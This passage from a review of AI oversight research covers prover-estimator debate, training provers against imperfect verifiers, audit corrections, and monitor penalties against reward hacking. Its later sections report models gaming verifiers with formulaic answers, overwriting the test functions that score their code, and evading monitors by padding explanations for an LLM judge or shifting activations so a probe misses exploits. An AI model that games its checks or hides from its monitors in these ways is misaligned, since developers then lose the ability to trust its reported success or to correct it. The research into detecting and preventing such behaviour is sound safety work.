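where $p_k$ is the estimator's previous probability for the current claim and $m_k$ is the probability that its new estimates imply. In the last round, $m_k$ is the judge's verdict, 0 or 1. The sign $s_k$ is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ grows from round to round. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. The prover also gets a small initial reward that is larger, on average, the more its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

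In the example with ten intervals, the estimator can give each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 0.9. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If it picks an interval at random and says the probability is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the prover can no longer profit from a flaw that neither player can find.

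An honest prover, by contrast, can catch a dishonest estimator. If the estimator denies a true claim, it must either give subclaim probabilities that contradict its denial or keep lying until the judge contradicts it. Because the weights grow, the prover gains more in the round where it catches the estimator than it lost in earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator gives its best reply, a prover at equilibrium answers correctly with probability above $1 - 4\varepsilon$, or 96% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The estimator needs more computation than the prover. The bound on how much more roughly quadruples with each additional subclaim per round, so each claim can have only a few subclaims.

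### The stability assumption

The theorem also requires that, on nearly all questions, the prover can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing each subclaim's probability by less than $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion's probability by less than $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is 1/2 in the main theorem. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, changes of less than one percentage point in the subclaims must move the conclusion by less than half a point. Without stability, an estimator could deny a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and the prover could not point to a large enough error in any of them.

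Few step-by-step calculations pass this test. The solution to the problem about ages needs two correct steps, 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. If the probability that each step is right falls from 1 to 0.99, the probability that both are right falls to 0.98, which is four times the permitted change. For a ten-step proof, the probability that every step is right falls to about 0.90. Barnes points out, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the definition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate.

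Independent evidence can make an argument stable. Suppose three separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion and the majority decides. If each is right with probability 0.99, the majority is right with probability 0.9997, well within the limit. But if all three rely on the same source and fail together, the probability is only 0.99 and the argument is unstable.

Stability affects whether an honest prover can win, but the guarantee against dishonest provers holds without it. However, if developers use majority votes to obtain stability, safety also depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post that specialists had not checked, argues that a prover could present correlated evidence that looks independent.

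### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of this protocol on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final subclaims were true.

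The estimator trained at every iteration to match these verdicts. Its loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The prover trained only at every fifth iteration. Its reward depended on both finding the estimator's errors and reaching correct final answers, so the reward was less purely adversarial than the one in the theory.

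Neither player clearly improved over 100 iterations. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model remained almost flat. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar problems. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

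Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not ensure that training will reach that equilibrium. Their results support this for small models. The results do not support the stronger claim in their abstract that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses, because a prover that hardly moves from its starting point has not learned an exploit. Guan and Hou also attribute the failure to the structure of the game rather than to scale, yet they list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations. They did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol prevents it.

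### Whether new rules can keep up

The MATS researchers do not know whether correcting the rules will eventually produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures will keep replacing the ones they fix. One reason for optimism is that some failures have identifiable causes. Feigned agreement, for example, depends on the critic having the last turn, which a developer can remove. Prover-estimator debate goes further than fixing individual failures, because under the theorem's assumptions its guarantee covers every dishonest strategy available to the prover, including those nobody has observed.

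The case for pessimism is that changing the rules often shifts the advantage from one player to the other. Letting the critic speak last can cause false rejections, and letting the prover speak last can cause false acceptances. Barnes considers the new protocol an impressive technical result but does not think it solves the examples in her original account of obfuscation. Her remaining hopes are that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or that a protocol can recognise when the debaters themselves would know where to look for a flaw.

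Rules about turns and rewards don't remove a judge's own biases. Another commenter asked what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as more probable. The prover could choose subclaims to exploit this bias, and the estimator would lose whether it contradicted the judge or repeated the judge's inconsistent opinions. Irving, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied that such bias could make the result unsafe even if people examined every branch of the argument. He thinks some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but calls the problem a big issue. He also says the estimator must know what the prover knows, which it may not if the prover is a much stronger model.

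Irving is nevertheless more hopeful than some critics about supervising very capable systems. In an August 2026 discussion transcribed by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute is much broader than debate, but it affects how much time one expects to have for finding and correcting failures.

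Barnes and Irving agree on the kind of experiment that would help. Barnes wants well-trained human judges to engage deeply with each debate, and wants success to mean reaching the right answer very reliably, not just beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving says most experiments since the original work on obfuscation have been too weak to detect the problem.

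## Known answers, audits and penalties during training

A developer who knows a few answers, or can pay experts to check a few solutions, can train one prover against one imperfect verifier and correct the prover's reward only on those samples. This takes fewer labels than training provers in helpful and sneaky roles, which requires a known answer to every problem. It also changes what the prover learns, whereas a stopping rule based on outside evaluations only determines when training ends.

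### One labelled problem in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems, using the model as its own verifier. After each solution, a second prompt asked the model whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90% and closely tracked that of a run whose reward was based on known answers.

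With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer and used phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen models as verifiers and averaging the four scores smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed.

Showing the verifier the known answers to a small share of the problems prevented the collapse. Accuracy remained stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the verifier's judgement of what is correct. But training updated the model only on the solutions it wrote, not on its verdicts, so the answers may have helped only through their effect on the reward.

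Suppose the prover's reward is the log of the probability that the verifier gives to "Yes". On unlabelled problems, this probability is 0.99 for an emphatic wrong solution and 0.95 for a correct one, so the wrong solution earns ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.04 more. On labelled problems, the wrong solution gets only 0.01 while the correct one still gets 0.95, so the wrong solution earns ln(0.95/0.01) ≈ 4.6 less. The prover cannot tell which problems are labelled, so correct solutions earn more on average once the labelled share exceeds about 0.9%. If the reward were the probability itself, the threshold would be about 4%.

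The result may therefore depend on the training algorithm. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide advantages by their standard deviation, so a large loss on a labelled problem kept its full size. With that division, labelled and unlabelled problems would count about equally in this example, and 1% would be far too few.

The task also helped, because the prover could already solve most of the problems and so had correct solutions to return to. On a task where it almost never succeeds, labels would lower the reward for exploits, but the prover would have few correct solutions to replace them with. It also helped that the labelled and unlabelled problems came from the same set. If experts could label only short proofs, a prover might learn to be careful with those and keep exploiting the verifier on long ones.

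### When reward rises as correctness falls

Moya and colleagues analyse training as gradient flow, in which the model's weights move smoothly in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. This simplification leaves out the noise and finite steps of real training. Their verifier is fixed, gives a reward of 1 or 0, and accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $C = p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

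$$\frac{dC}{dt} = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from fewer rejected answers, and the second is the loss as accepted answers shift towards exploits. Approval never falls under gradient flow, so reward rises while correctness falls whenever the loss is larger than the gain.

Two effects determine whether $q$ grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is that exploits contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are. The second, leakage, occurs when the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones are even stronger in exploits. For example, if correct solutions are tidier than rejected ones and exploits are tidier still, learning to be tidy favours exploits.

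The rejected answers can therefore affect whether correctness falls early, falls later or keeps rising. Simulations that started with the same acceptance rate and the same share of exploits produced all three outcomes when only the features of the rejected answers differed.

Suppose a prover answers the problem about ages with 75 in 70% of attempts, 45 in 20% and 36 in 10%, and the verifier accepts 75 and 45. Each answer has one adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. Both accepted answers earn a reward of 1, but the flow raises the weight of 75 three and a half times as fast as that of 45, because the prover writes 75 three and a half times as often. Approval rises by 0.013 per unit of training time, while the probability of 45, the correct answer, falls by 0.005.

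### What the training record can reveal

In this case, the training record contains the same answers, rewards and updates whether 45, 75 or both are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using this record alone can reliably tell whether the verifier has accepted any errors. Even a developer who knows that one of the two answers is wrong cannot tell which from the record. An update that makes 75 rarer and 45 more common would help if 75 is the wrong answer but do harm if 45 is.

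This rules out a guarantee, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. The proof also assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the task, but anyone who can solve the problem about ages knows that 75 is wrong.

### Projected audit correction

An audit supplies the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training:

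$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{g \cdot g}\,g\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of the model's weights, $g$ is the direction that raises approval fastest, $h$ is the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. The fraction removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$, so at that moment approval rises as fast as it would without the correction. If the audits cover every accepted error, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

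Suppose an audit reveals that 75 is wrong, and $\lambda$ is 1. The table shows how fast each probability changes.

| Training | 45 (correct) | 75 (audited error) | 36 (rejected) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only | −0.005 | +0.018 | −0.013 | +0.013 |
| With $h$ subtracted directly | +0.046 | −0.050 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| With the projected correction | +0.039 | −0.026 | −0.013 | +0.013 |

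Subtracting $h$ directly also pushes the probability of 75 down, but it makes the rejected answer more common. The projected correction avoids this, though at strengths below about 0.41 the probability of 75 would still rise.

Moya and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits with six pairs of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and an error earlier on, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

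Ordinary training raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% and lowered accuracy from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the projected correction and audits of every accepted answer, accuracy reached 97.2%. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, accuracy reached 95.2%.

The experiment supports audits more strongly than the projection. Subtracting $h$ directly gave final accuracies of 98.4% and 96.1%, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. The researchers made the correction at least as large as the ordinary update, so a few audits could have as much influence as the verifier. The model also had one common exploit, so most audits of wrong answers helped to suppress it. An exploit in 1% of accepted answers would have about a 48% chance of appearing in none of the 72 audits.

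### Discarding flagged samples or penalising them

Developers can also run a monitor on every sample and either discard flagged samples or subtract a penalty from their reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared these options using Qwen3-4B and programming problems. The model could redefine the function that ran the tests, so this was tampering with the scoring code rather than over-optimisation. A program earned 0.5 for being valid code and 3 more for passing the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned the exploit in all ten runs.

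Even with a perfect monitor, discarding flagged programs did not stop the model from learning the exploit in four of ten runs. The monitor flagged only wrong programs that passed because they had overwritten the tests. It left unflagged correct programs that also overwrote the tests, which earned full reward, and near-misses that failed even their own tests, which could still earn 0.5 for being valid code.

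The table gives the advantages, before any division by the standard deviation, for an invented group of 16 programs. The penalty is 3.

| Program | Number | No monitor | Discarding | Penalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tests untouched | 3 | +1.5 | +2 | +2.25 |
| Wrong, tests untouched | 7 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Correct, tests overwritten | 1 | +1.5 | +2 | +2.25 |
| Wrong, fails its own tests | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
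| Wrong, passes its own tests | 4 | +1.5 | None | −0.75 |
| Total for overwriting the tests | 6 | +6 | +1 | −1.5 |

Discarding flagged programs removes most of the wrong programs that overwrote the tests but keeps all the wrong programs that did not. Overwriting then appears to be correlated with success, so training can still encourage it. Penalising flagged programs instead reverses the net effect, because they stay in the group and count against overwriting.

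Penalties work less well when the monitor has weaknesses that the prover can exploit. Wong and colleagues tested two such monitors, a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the prover's internal activations. With a penalty from either one, the prover still learned the exploit in most runs. With the judge, it added explanations after the code in 29% of exploits, compared with 5% without a monitor. With the probe, it first used exploits that the probe already missed, then shifted its activations so that the probe missed more.

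A monitor with random errors would have no pattern of mistakes to exploit. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time would then earn more on average than an exploit if the monitor were right more than 82.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the exploit earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average and the honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, the exploit earns 1.4 and the honest attempt earns 0.65.

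The size of the penalty involves a similar trade-off. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the exploit. With the largest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses, such as a program that only printed "Hello, world!". In another run, a penalty suppressed the exploit completely, but the probe's detection rate for known exploits fell from 89% to 48%, so it would be a poor monitor if the exploit appeared later.

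Wong and colleagues still recommend discarding flagged outputs when the monitor is a probe, because doing so did not cause the prover to shift its activations. They also lower the threshold for flagging, which catches more near-misses but also discards more honest work. Together with easier training problems, this approach reduced a medical model's agreement with patients' wrong suggestions by 22.4 percentage points. In a biography-writing task, it reduced invented facts only slightly. Discarding offered no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

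### A stronger KL penalty

A KL penalty requires neither labels nor a monitor. Moya and colleagues show that if a prover starts at the reference model with approval $p_0$, the divergence under gradient flow cannot exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. They also use a standard inequality, which shows that a divergence of $K$ can change the probability of exploits by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$.

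To guarantee that exploits rise by no more than five percentage points when initial approval is 0.6, a developer needs $K$ to be at most 0.005 and $\beta$ at least 80. But the same inequality applies to correct answers, so accuracy could not rise by more than five points either. A weak penalty may do little to prevent exploits. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in all their runs, and the model still learned the exploit in the ten unmonitored ones.

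A more selective penalty may partly avoid this drawback. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt and leaves the response free to change. On three tasks, this kept the rate of exploits below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training, with equal or better accuracy. The penalty is meant to preserve how the model represents the task, so it may help less with exploits that do not depend on changing that representation. It also uses no information about correctness, so the limits that Moya and colleagues proved still apply.

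### Errors that the auditor cannot recognise

Known answers, audits and monitors can correct only the errors they identify. If an expert also misreads the problem about ages and accepts 75, an audit does not correct the error.

Partial knowledge can speed up the growth of an unrecognised exploit. Suppose the prover writes the correct answer, 45, in 20% of attempts, 75 in 40%, a subtler wrong answer in 30% and 36 in 10%. The verifier accepts the first three, and the auditor recognises only 75 as wrong. With a strength of 1, the projected correction lowers the probability of 75 at a rate of 0.066. The correct answer gains 0.024, but the subtler error gains 0.053, because the projection keeps the correction from lowering the approval rate and the verifier accepts both answers.

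A stronger auditor would recognise more errors, and using it on a sample of answers costs less than using it as the verifier throughout. Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers often choose weak verifiers partly because of the cost of strong ones. They also caution that their panel of three stronger models is a better reference than the training verifier but not ground truth, so an exploit that fools all three would count as a correct answer.
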